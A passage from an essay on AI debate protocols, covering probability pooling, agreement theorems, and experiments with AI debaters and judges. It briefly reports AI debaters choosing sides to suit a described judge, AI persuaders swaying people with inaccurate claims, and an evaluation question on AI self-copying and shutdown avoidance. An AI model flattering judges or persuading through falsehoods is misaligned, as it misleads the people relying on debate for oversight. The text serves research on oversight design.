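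The equal weights were also less neutral than they appear, because the experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. If the two ratings were identical, giving each of the three effects a third of the weight would be the same as giving injury two thirds and stopping power one third. A value panel that rates several effects separately could make the same mistake whenever two of them measure nearly the same thing.

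### AI debaters on subjective questions

None of these precedents involved AI. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how a debate before a value panel might go. This is the experiment in which AI models tended to choose the side that suited the judge described to them. The researchers began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and dropped those on which any model's answer changed with the wording. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. The judge described to the debaters was fictional. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate, and the researchers told it to be objective.

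The judge usually favoured the same answer to a question regardless of who defended it.

| Format | Judgments per question | Agreement between judgments |
|---|---|---|
| One model answers the judge's questions | 8 | 77.7% |
| Debaters take turns | 12 | 85.9% |
| Debaters argue at the same time | 24 | 84.5% |

If these figures give the share of judgments on the more popular side, a judge who chose at random would score about 64%, 61% and 58%, since one side usually gets more than half by chance. The judge was therefore much more consistent than a random one. Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial part.

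Such stability would be worrying in a jury, because jurors should change their minds when they hear good evidence. It is more welcome in a value panel, where members' ratings should reflect their own values rather than the debaters' skill. But the experiment cannot show whether the judge's values or its factual beliefs were stable. One question was whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity, and the answer depends on both.

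Debating skill still made a difference. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates, even though each model argued both sides of every question. When debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker by a statistically significant margin in five of the six model pairings. The quality of an argument was a poor guide to its success. Models were less persuasive when they argued against their own views, even though GPT-5 rated their arguments on that side as clearer and more relevant when it compared individual arguments.

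The only judge was an AI, so these results are weak evidence about how a panel of people would behave. The debaters were models from 2024 and 2025, and more capable models might be better at changing a judge's mind.

### Rules for the designer

The evidence supports several rules for keeping the two questions apart.

1. Ask the value panel what matters before anyone writes the states. In Denver, policy-makers chose the effects and experts then rated them. A panel in Minnesota would have needed to add land rights to a list that began with health.

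2. Fix the states and the descriptions of outcomes before either debate begins. A neutral referee should write them, and both debaters should have a chance to object. Each state needs a test that will show whether it occurred, and each outcome needs enough detail, including the size of its effects, for the panel to rate it.

3. Give uncertain consequences to the jury. If panel members disagree about what would follow from a state, and the disagreement could change the verdict, the designer should divide the state.

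4. Ask jurors for probabilities without telling them the panel's ratings, and have them record how they treated weak or conflicting evidence.

5. Check whether the panel's list counts the same effect twice.

6. Have the debaters submit their arguments at the same time, or repeat the debate with the order reversed.

The designer can also test whether the separation is working. Two juries could hear identical evidence about enforcement, with one told that a mistake would cost a few firms some money and the other that it would kill people. If their probabilities differ much, the jurors are letting values into their forecasts. Similarly, two panels could rate the same outcomes after hearing different forecasts of how likely each state is. If their ratings differ, members are not taking the states as given, and the designer should rewrite the descriptions before using the formula.

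## Combining the jurors' probabilities

The split protocol's formula takes a single probability for each state, but jurors, whether people or AI models, will usually report different ones. The designer has to choose how to pool them, and the choice can change the verdict.

Let pᵢ(s) be juror i's probability for state s, and let cᵢ be that juror's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Linear pooling takes the weighted average:

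p(s) = Σᵢ cᵢpᵢ(s).

Geometric pooling raises each juror's probability to the power of that juror's weight and multiplies the results together:

p(s) = k × Πᵢ pᵢ(s)^cᵢ,

where k is the number that makes the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. For two jurors with equal weights, this means taking the square root of the product of their probabilities for each state and then rescaling.

Suppose one juror puts the probability of light enforcement at 99% and the other puts it at 50%. Linear pooling gives 74.5% and geometric pooling gives about 91%. If the industry faction makes up the whole value panel, the licensing bill needs a probability above 75%, so it fails under linear pooling and passes under geometric pooling.

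### Evidence that arrives during the debate

Jurors hear a debate one argument at a time, so a pooling method should handle new evidence well. Suppose two equally weighted jurors give light enforcement probabilities of 90% and 10%. A debater then produces a staffing plan that the regulator would be four times as likely to write if it intended light enforcement as if it did not. Both jurors accept that ratio.

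The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Here, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds by four. The jury could pool its members' probabilities and then update the result, or each juror could update before pooling.

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
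| Linear pooling | 50% becomes 80% | 97.3% and 30.8% average to 64% |
| Geometric pooling | 50% becomes 80% | 97.3% and 30.8% combine to 80% |

Under linear pooling, the result depends on whether the jurors learn new information before or after they pool their probabilities. One order gives 80% and the other 64%, although the jurors start with the same opinions and learn the same thing. With a panel made up entirely of the industry faction, the bill is worth +0.2 at 80% and −0.44 at 64%. Dietrich warns that someone could manipulate such a group by delaying information. For example, a debater could hold back the staffing plan until the jury had pooled its probabilities.

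The problem arises because a simple average ignores how well each juror predicted the evidence. The juror at 90% considered the staffing plan almost three times as likely as the other juror did. Updating the average by Bayes' rule therefore shifts the weights from 50% each to 74% and 26%, and averaging 97.3% and 30.8% with those weights gives 80% again. But to use these weights, the jury would have to record what every juror expected before each new piece of evidence. Dietrich notes that with three or more states, basing the weights only on people's current beliefs and values doesn't work unless one person gets all the weight.

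Geometric pooling needs no such record. With two states, the pooled odds are the product of the jurors' odds, each raised to the power of that juror's weight. If there are two jurors with weights of ½ and each juror's odds rise fourfold, the pooled odds rise by a factor of 4^½ × 4^½ = 4.

Dietrich shows how linear pooling can upset a group's plans in a variant of the duel with three states: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The second man is reckless and gives his own death a utility of 0.

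| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Geometric pool | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

With the two men's utilities averaged, a duel is worth +0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if he loses, so the group initially opposes it under either pool. Then both men learn that the second has no better weapon. Updating the linear pool's original probability by Bayes' rule gives the first man an 83% chance of winning, which makes the duel worth +0.08. But averaging the men's updated probabilities gives 72%, which makes it worth −0.19. A group using the linear pool would therefore plan to fight if the weapons were equal, then abandon the plan on learning that they were. The geometric pool gives 80% whether the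 group pools before or after updating, which makes the duel worth +0.01.

### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich proved that, given certain assumptions, geometric pooling is the only method that avoids this inconsistency. He considers rules that turn people's probabilities and utilities into the group's, and imposes three conditions.

1. If everyone learns that some states are false, the group's new preferences are the ones Bayes' rule produces from its old preferences.

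2. If everyone has the same probabilities for all states and is indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too.

3. The group's preferences change continuously with its members' preferences, without sudden jumps.

Only linear-geometric rules meet these conditions. They take a weighted sum of people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and pool their probabilities geometrically.

Dietrich also proves a version for beliefs alone, which suits a factual jury. If a jury updates by Bayes' rule, adopts any set of probabilities that all its members share, and avoids sudden jumps in its combined probabilities, it must use geometric pooling. A designer can use this version for the jury and Harsanyi's theorem for the panel's utilities.

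The proof assumes that the group maximises expected utility and that there is at least one state nobody has ruled out. The rule must also work for every combination of beliefs that leaves at least one such state. In the basic version, people's values stay fixed. An extended version lets them change, and the weights may then depend on people's values but not on their beliefs.

The theorem does not hold when there are exactly two states, such as light and strict enforcement. Learning that one is false leaves only the other, so linear pooling passes the test as well. Debaters also seldom prove that a state is impossible, and usually offer evidence that makes it more or less likely, as the staffing plan did. For such evidence, statisticians have a separate condition called external Bayesianity, which requires the result to be the same whether pooling comes before or after updating. Geometric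 pooling satisfies it even with two states, but so do some other methods. The case for geometric pooling in an ordinary debate is therefore good, but less conclusive than it appears from the theorem.

Geometric pooling also gives jurors with extreme probabilities a lot of influence. If one juror gives a state zero probability, its pooled probability is zero, whatever the others think. Dietrich thinks it reasonable to assume that nobody rules out the true state, since nobody can have conclusive evidence against the truth. However, a juror might wrongly believe she has such evidence, so a dishonest debater could eliminate the true state by convincing only one juror that it is impossible.

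Even one juror's very small probability can greatly lower the geometric pool. Suppose four jurors give light enforcement a probability of 90% and a fifth gives it 0.01%. The average is 72%, but the geometric pool is only about 48%. If the designer requires all answers to lie between 1% and 99%, the lowest answer the fifth juror can give is 1%, which raises the pool to about 70%.

### When geometric pooling overrules the jurors

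Geometric pooling can also reject an option that every juror favours, even when they all have the same values. Suppose both jurors put the chance of light enforcement at 49%, but they disagree about whether strict enforcement would come from inspectors or from the courts.

| | Strict, through inspectors | Strict, through the courts | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Juror 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
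| Linear pool | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.49 |
| Geometric pool | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.776 |

An option pays +1 if enforcement is strict, whatever the source, and −1 if it is light. Each juror expects 0.51 − 0.49 = +0.02 and would accept the option. The linear pool gives the same expected payoff, but the geometric pool gives about −0.55, which would mean refusing. The payoff depends only on whether enforcement is strict or light. Every juror puts the chance of light enforcement at 49%, but the geometric pool raises it to 78%.

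The result depends on how the designer divides the states. If the list had contained only strict and light enforcement, each juror would have said 51% and 49%, and the geometric pool would have given the same figures. This complicates the earlier advice to divide a state when panel members disagree about its consequences, because dividing it may change the jury's forecast as well as the panel's ratings.

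Linear pooling avoids this problem, as long as the jurors' own probabilities stay the same when the designer divides or merges states. Dietrich doubts they will. A more detailed list may make people think of possibilities they had overlooked, which can also change their views on the ones they had already considered.

Whether the geometric pool's result is a mistake depends on why the jurors disagree. Juror 1 may have good evidence that the courts will not act, and Juror 2 may have equally good evidence that the inspectors will not. Their combined evidence would then be a reason to doubt that enforcement will be strict at all. (Mongin and Pivato call the extreme case, in which each person has ruled out a different possibility, complementary ignorance.) If the three states were equally likely at the start and the jurors' evidence is independent, the correct probability of light enforcement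 is 96%, found by multiplying the jurors' probabilities and rescaling. The geometric pool's 78% would then be too low, and the linear pool's 49% much too low.

But if both jurors heard the same debate and interpreted it differently, neither has evidence that the other lacks, so overruling them is much harder to justify.

A designer probably can't have the advantages of both linear and geometric pooling. Gilboa and colleagues' condition, which respects unanimity when people agree on the relevant probabilities, leads to linear pooling, while consistent updating leads to geometric pooling. Dietrich conjectures that a rule can satisfy both requirements only by always adopting the same person's beliefs.

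### When unanimous jurors are too cautious

Linear and geometric pooling both leave the jurors' probabilities unchanged if the jurors agree about every state. This can waste evidence. Suppose two jurors begin by thinking that light and strict enforcement are equally likely. Each then sees different, independent evidence and moves to 80% for the same one. Each piece of evidence must have raised the odds from 1 to 4, so the two together raise them to 16, a probability of about 94%.

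The general formula for independent evidence is

combined odds = starting odds × Πᵢ (juror i's odds ÷ starting odds).

The same two answers of 80% can therefore support quite different conclusions.

| What both jurors believed at the start | What the evidence did to each juror's odds | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Multiplied them by 4 | 94% |
| 80% | Left them unchanged | 80% |
| 90% | Multiplied them by 4/9 | 64% |

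In the last row, both jurors found evidence against light enforcement, so their combined evidence should reduce their confidence in it further. A designer who sees only the final answers cannot tell these cases apart. Also asking jurors for their probabilities before the debate would help distinguish them.

The formula is reliable only if the evidence is independent. If the two jurors reached 80% after hearing the same argument, combining their probabilities to get 94% would count that argument twice. With seven jurors, the same mistake would raise the odds to 4⁷, or more than 16,000, to one.

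Mongin uses cases like these to reject the probabilistic analogue of the Pareto principle. According to this principle, if everyone thinks one event is more likely than another, an observer should think so too. His counterexample is the urn, where two people who privately draw white balls agree on the wrong answer. He expects similar trouble whenever three conditions hold:

- people have different private information and have updated on it;
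- the observer can learn about that information only from their probabilities;
- they have not told each other those probabilities.

Linear pooling always obeys the principle, so Mongin thinks the example casts doubt on linear pooling too. Geometric pooling has the same weakness here, because it also combines two reports of 10% into 10%.

The problem also affects preferences. A bet that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise has an expected utility equal to the event's probability. A group that always follows its members when they agree on both beliefs and values must therefore also follow their unanimous probability comparisons. So Mongin concludes that the Pareto principle is faulty even when restricted to people who agree on both.

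Jurors who hear one debate share most of their evidence, so Mongin's first condition holds only for what they already knew. The condition would hold much more fully if, to save time, the designer gave each juror a separate debate. The designer could then let the jurors see each other's probabilities. The two jurors at 80% would each infer what the other had learned and move to 94%, and pooling would leave that figure unchanged. One exchange is not always enough, and Mongin conjectures that no fixed number of exchanges rules out misleading agreement in every case.

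### Panels that vote and panels that talk

The experiments on groups of judges tested votes and discussions rather than pooling formulas, but they offer some evidence on how to choose jurors. For their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three rounds of up to 100 words each. The study collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from AI models.

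Voting improved the groups' accuracy, but their members never met. The researchers formed 72 groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate, and counted their separate answers as votes. Weighting the votes by confidence produced only two more correct groups than counting them equally, both before and after the debate.

There is other evidence that people's confidence was informative. Of the judgments the researchers pooled to study confidence, 61.3% were correct after the debate. Among those made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were correct, but these were only 27.6% of the judgments.

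Other participants discussed the debate for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1, but their accuracy did not improve. If jurors reported probabilities after such a discussion, the pooled probability would probably be more extreme but no more accurate.

The AI panels had three or seven members. The researchers told some judges on each panel to hold a true general belief about the topic and the others to hold a false one, splitting them two to one or four to three. They ran every debate with both a panel where most judges held the true belief and a panel where most held the false one. The following results are for panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

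| Procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| Discussion with separate final answers | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| Discussion with forced consensus | 49.0% | 44.0% |

The "before" figure for forced consensus was measured after the debate but before the discussion. The other three were measured before the debate, so those changes include the effect of reading the debate. Only the fall under forced consensus was statistically significant. In that condition, judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. When the panel did not have to agree, the figures were 25.1% and 8.2%.

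Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-member panels drawn from five different models, while accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of one model. But Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in the diverse panels different demographic identities, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models. They did not test voting in diverse panels, and they describe all their group results as preliminary.

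Increasing the panel from three members to seven made no significant difference under any procedure. This is weaker evidence against large juries than it seems, because the researchers made sure that half the panels started with a mistaken majority. A larger panel has little chance to correct an error that the researchers have given to most of its members.

### Jurors who check the arguments

A group of judges is unlikely to do well if none of them examines the arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied single AI judges weaker than the debaters. One model proposed a solution to a problem and argued for it, and a critic said whether it agreed. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues without a critic.

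The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with five pairings of debater and judge. It measured performance by macro-F1, which weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | How often the judge checked the arguments, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
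| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 25–53% |

The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the two pairings where debate failed, judges without a critic checked the arguments 61% to 82% of the time. With a critic, they checked less often and tended to summarise the critic's opinion. The critic in these pairings was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Where debate worked, the critic was better at this than the judge, and the judge checked what the critic said.

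The gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues also caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule and the result may not extend to questions whose answers nobody can verify. How the law will be enforced is one such question, at least until it takes effect.

Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases when it saw only the opening statements. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra reply helped a weaker judge, but training may explain the difference. Their debaters learned from the judge's decisions, which rewarded them for finding its weaknesses, while Elasky and colleagues did no training. Extra rebuttals may be worth adding only when debaters are trying to exploit the jury.

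### Choosing the jury

More jurors help if each is right more often than not and they make different mistakes. If each juror has a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three jurors is right 65% of the time and a majority vote of seven is right 71% of the time. Seven copies of one model that make identical mistakes are still right 60% of the time. If each independent juror has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of seven is right 29% of the time.

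Before deciding how many jurors to use, a designer should test candidates on questions with known answers to see whether they check the debaters' claims and how often they make the same mistakes as each other. Three different jurors who check the arguments are probably better than seven copies of a model that summarises them. The candidates should also give probabilities in the test, because their confidence can be badly misleading. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false general belief were right only 8% of the time after reading a debate, but their average confidence was about 80 out of 100.

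Even different jurors will share some errors if they all hear the same misleading argument. Giving them separate debates with different debaters would make their evidence more independent, but the designer would have to combine that evidence as well as their opinions. If the jurors have heard the same debate, the designer should pool the answers they give before any discussion. Jurors who have heard different evidence should share it and their probabilities before the designer pools their answers, because neither pooling formula can recover what each of them knows.

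## Requiring agreement on the facts first

A split protocol never overrules a unanimous panel if all the members hold the same beliefs and the formula uses those beliefs. One remedy is therefore to get the members to agree on the facts before calculating anything. This is a stronger requirement than having them judge the options by the jury's figure, because they have to believe the figure they use. The protocol needs four changes.

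1. Panel members rate the outcomes first, so that they cannot adjust their ratings to suit the forecast.

2. The debaters argue about the states before the jury and the panel together.

3. Jurors and panel members each report their probabilities, see everyone else's, and question the debaters about whatever still divides them. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.

4. Once the forecasts are close enough, the formula combines the jury's probability with the panel's ratings. If they are still too far apart after the last round, there is no verdict.

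The jury's forecast must also be close to the panel's, because an outside jury can overrule even a panel that agrees on everything.

In the licensing example, the industry faction backs the bill only if it thinks light enforcement is more than 75% likely, and the safety faction only if it thinks light enforcement is less than 25% likely. Both therefore back the bill only when their estimates differ by more than 50 percentage points. If the debate moves those estimates from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, each faction expects to lose 0.2 and the whole panel opposes the bill. The formula had already rejected the bill at equal faction weights, so its verdict now matches the panel's.

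When the factions have unequal weights, the verdict depends on which figure they agree on. If the industry faction has 90% of the weight, the bill scores +0.12 when everyone agrees on 85%, and −1 when everyone agrees on 50%.

### How close the forecasts must be

A 50-point gap is small enough for the licensing bill only because each faction loses so much under the enforcement it doesn't want. Suppose each faction still gains 1 under the enforcement it wants but loses less under the other kind.

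| Loss under unwanted enforcement | Industry faction backs the bill above | Safety faction backs the bill below | Gap at which unanimous support ends | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 50 points | −1 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | −0.25 |
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 47.6% | 4.8 points | −0.05 |

Ignoring the required gap does less harm as the gap shrinks. In the last row, factions 10 points apart might both want a bill that the formula rejects, but the formula scores that bill only slightly below zero.

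This holds generally when there are two states. If every member's forecast is within ε of the jury's and everyone expects to gain from an option, the option's score can fall below zero by at most ε times the weighted average of the difference between each member's gains in the two states. That average is 4 for the licensing bill, so a tolerance of 5 percentage points limits the shortfall to 0.2.

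Conflict remains possible at any tolerance above zero. Kensei Nakamura proves this in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* for people with graded beliefs, who find some forecasts more plausible than others. Such a person ranks one option at least as high as another if it does at least as well under the forecasts she finds most plausible and not too much worse under the rest. The less plausible a forecast, the larger the shortfall she accepts.

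The group also has a graded view, and it must rank one option at least as high as another whenever all its members do. If the members' values are diverse enough, every forecast that the group finds most plausible must also be most plausible to each member whose utilities carry weight. So when no forecast is most plausible to everyone, the group must give at least one member's utilities no weight. This holds even if the industry faction finds 51% most plausible, the safety faction finds 49% most plausible, and each considers the other's figure almost as good.

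Nakamura's proof constructs an option that matters to only one person. Suppose, for example, that the group settles on a 50% chance of light enforcement, while the industry faction believes the chance is 51%. Under the option, the industry faction gains 0.495 if enforcement is light and loses 0.505 if it is strict, and the safety faction is unaffected. The industry faction expects to gain 0.005 from this option, but the group expects a loss of 0.005. The same conflict appears with graded beliefs once the stakes are small enough.

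Like the earlier theorems, this one covers every conceivable option. A debate involves only a few, so the designer can check them directly by working out, for each pair, which option each member prefers given her own latest forecast. If every member prefers one option but the formula ranks the other higher, the forecasts are still too far apart.

Testing whether the formula picks the same winner with each member's forecast would not be enough. At equal weights, the licensing bill fails with every forecast, so the formula would pass that test from the start even though the whole panel disagreed with the result. The designer also has to repeat the direct check whenever someone adds an option, because anyone who knows how the members still differ could draft an amendment that exploits those differences.

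### Why discussion might produce agreement

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people cannot knowingly disagree. They must update by Bayes' rule and share a common prior, so they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. Each must also know the other's current probability, know that the other knows hers, and so on. Their probabilities are then equal, even if neither knows what evidence the other has.

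Two people who meet for the first time do not yet have this knowledge. Aaronson recounts in *The Complexity of Agreement* that the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied what happens when two such people take turns announcing their current estimates. If there are finitely many possible states, the estimates eventually match.

In a small example, the regulator has six equally likely staffing plans, numbered 1 to 6, and enforcement will be light only under plans 2 and 3. An industry member knows which pair the real plan belongs to (1–2, 3–4 or 5–6). A safety member knows whether it is in 1–3 or 4–6. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The real plan is number 1.

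The industry member says 50%. The safety member, who knows that the plan is 1, 2 or 3, says 67%. The industry member says 50% again. If the plan had been 3, she would have known that it was 3 or 4, and the safety member's answer would have ruled out 4 and raised her estimate to 100%. Her repeated answer therefore rules out plan 3, and the safety member lowers their estimate to 50%.

Aaronson proved that two people with a common prior can, with high probability, bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging a number of bits on the order of 1/ε². This bound doesn't depend on how much they know. Reducing ε from 10 points to 5 quadruples it, and in a larger group where everyone can address everyone else, it grows in proportion to the number of people. Working out what to say is much harder than exchanging the messages, and Aaronson describes his own procedure for people with limited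 computing power as impractical.

He also points out that real people don't behave as the theorem predicts. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. If the theorem's assumptions hold, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Similarly, the industry faction should expect the safety faction to move to about 90% after hearing its forecast of 90%. If it expects the safety faction to stay near 10%, at least one assumption doesn't hold.

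The common prior is the assumption most likely to fail. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls it problematic and reports scepticism about applying Aumann's result to practical disagreements. One defence of the assumption is that differences in upbringing or career are just different evidence, so two people must have shared a prior before those differences arose. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) drops the assumption and has people exchange messages until they reach a common prior. Its worst-case bound on the messages needed after that grows with the seventh power of the number of people, so the bound for a panel of ten is about 78,000 times the bound for a panel of two. Most conversations could be far shorter than the bound.

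This kind of agreement need not be accurate. Aaronson sets aside whether the shared estimate matches reality, and notes that two people who ignored their evidence and both said 50% would agree at once. Even careful people can agree too early. Suppose enforcement will be strict only if the minister and the chief inspector both support the law or both oppose it, and each is equally likely to do either. One panel member knows the minister's view and the other knows the chief inspector's. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately, even though together they know the answer. The panel should therefore exchange evidence as well as probabilities.

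### Whether real disagreements narrow

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They chose the judges after screening 650 people. The judges assessed 121 specific claims about the disease that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks filter air less well than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In another 448, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random.

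| | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after hearing one side |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved both groups by about 7 points. Its advantage over hearing one side was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones, though the second figure was not statistically significant. Mainstream judges also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often, in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of one-sided sessions.

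These results show more clearly that the judges became more accurate than that the two groups came to agree. Mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate before the debates and remained so afterwards. If their errors were independent, a mainstream judge and a sceptical judge would have given the same answer to a claim about 53% of the time before a debate and 58% afterwards.

The judges' initial confidence matters more for the licensing factions. After a debate, judges corrected 61.5% of their wrong answers when their initial confidence was below 40 out of 100, 50.0% when it was moderate, and 33.3% when it was above 70. Factions that start at 90% and 10% resemble the most confident judges, and they can't look up the answer in a scientific paper.

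A longer attempt to resolve a disagreement about the future had less success. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The participants were 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a near-permanent collapse, and 11 who thought this very unlikely. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group spent a median of 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might change their minds.

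The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, but arguments did not cause all of that. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited how governments and the public had responded to AI risk. If the gap between the licensing factions also shrank by a fifth, they would move to about 82% and 18%, and both would still want the bill.

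Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The groups differed in broader outlook. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the concerned group gave such reasoning more weight.

The institute had chosen these participants because they disagreed, and nobody can check the answer for decades. In an earlier tournament, AI experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term developments. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share persuasive arguments, did not materially change either side's views on the long-run risks. A panel might do better on a much easier question, such as how a regulator will enforce a law next year.

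*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists who had worked with their opponents. About 34% of responses described some change of belief, 24% described none, and the other 41% said it was complicated, often because the collaboration had shown when each theory worked but not which was better overall. A licensing panel could reach a similar result if its members worked out which conditions would lead to each kind of enforcement.

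### Agreement without truth

A panel might also agree because the debaters are persuasive. Suppose a false staffing plan convinces everyone, including the jury, that light enforcement is 90% likely. If the industry faction has 90% of the weight, the bill scores +0.28 and passes. If enforcement then turns out to be strict, the bill is worth −2.6. The check for contradictions would not catch this error, because no member's preference was overruled.

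In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) show why this is a serious risk. In four experiments with 6,923 people, they compared AI models with human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. In text conversations about UK policies, the AI models moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than these debaters did.

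The AI models' persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters given extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied.

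Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so they resemble the COVID-19 experiment's one-sided sessions more than its debates. An opponent can expose a false claim, which may be why debate, but not one-sided argument, made the judges in that experiment more accurate. Persuasion can also correct mistakes. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which conversations with an AI that used evidence tailored to each person substantially and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

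An opponent can't answer 37 claims in a few short turns, so the designer should limit the number of claims each debater may make as well as the length of the turns. Part of the jury could hear a separate debate between different models. If those jurors' forecast were very different from the panel's, the designer would have reason to distrust the agreement.

The designer should also find out whether the agreement lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the conversations and found that the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That study measured opinions about policies, and changes in forecasts might last longer. But if those changes faded at the same rate, factions that met at 50% after a debate would drift back to about 84% and 16%. Both would then support the bill again, perhaps soon after the protocol had rejected it. Asking the panel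 to forecast again a few weeks after the debate, before issuing a verdict, would detect some of this drift.

### When the panel does not converge

The designer should not make the panel continue until it agrees. Pressure to agree can reduce accuracy, as it did among the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment, and it gives an advantage to whoever is most stubborn.

A fixed tolerance creates a similar problem, because one faction can block a verdict by refusing to change its forecast. Suppose the industry faction has 90% of the weight and the debate convinces everyone that light enforcement is 90% likely. The bill is about to pass, and the safety faction now expects to lose 2.6 if it does. If the safety faction keeps reporting 10%, the forecasts never come within the tolerance and the bill fails. Rewarding accurate forecasts would not prevent this, because nobody finds out how a law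 would have been enforced if it never passes.

Checking directly for contradictions is safer. If the safety faction falsely reports 10%, it appears to support the bill. The formula supports the bill too, so there is no contradiction and the verdict goes ahead. One faction can't fake a unanimous preference alone. The protocol should therefore issue a verdict whenever the formula doesn't contradict the panel's unanimous view, even if the members still disagree about the facts. It should publish their forecasts with the verdict.

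If a contradiction remains after the last round, the designer should ask what the panel expects to learn soon. Suppose both factions think light enforcement is 95% likely if the next budget leaves out money for new inspectors and 5% likely if it includes the money. The industry faction thinks there is a 6% chance that the budget will include the money, and the safety faction thinks there is a 94% chance. They disagree only about the budget, so the protocol can adjourn until the government publishes it.

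Waiting is worthwhile only if the answer would bring the forecasts closer together. The designer can test this by asking members what they would forecast under each answer. In the AI risk project, Rosenberg and colleagues worked with the participants to come up with about 250 ideas for such questions. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between forecasts.

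The legislature may also be able to settle the disputed fact by writing the number of inspections into the bill. The factions would then no longer have to guess how strict enforcement would be. They would disagree openly about which kind of law they wanted, and the formula could weigh their ratings without contradicting a unanimous panel.

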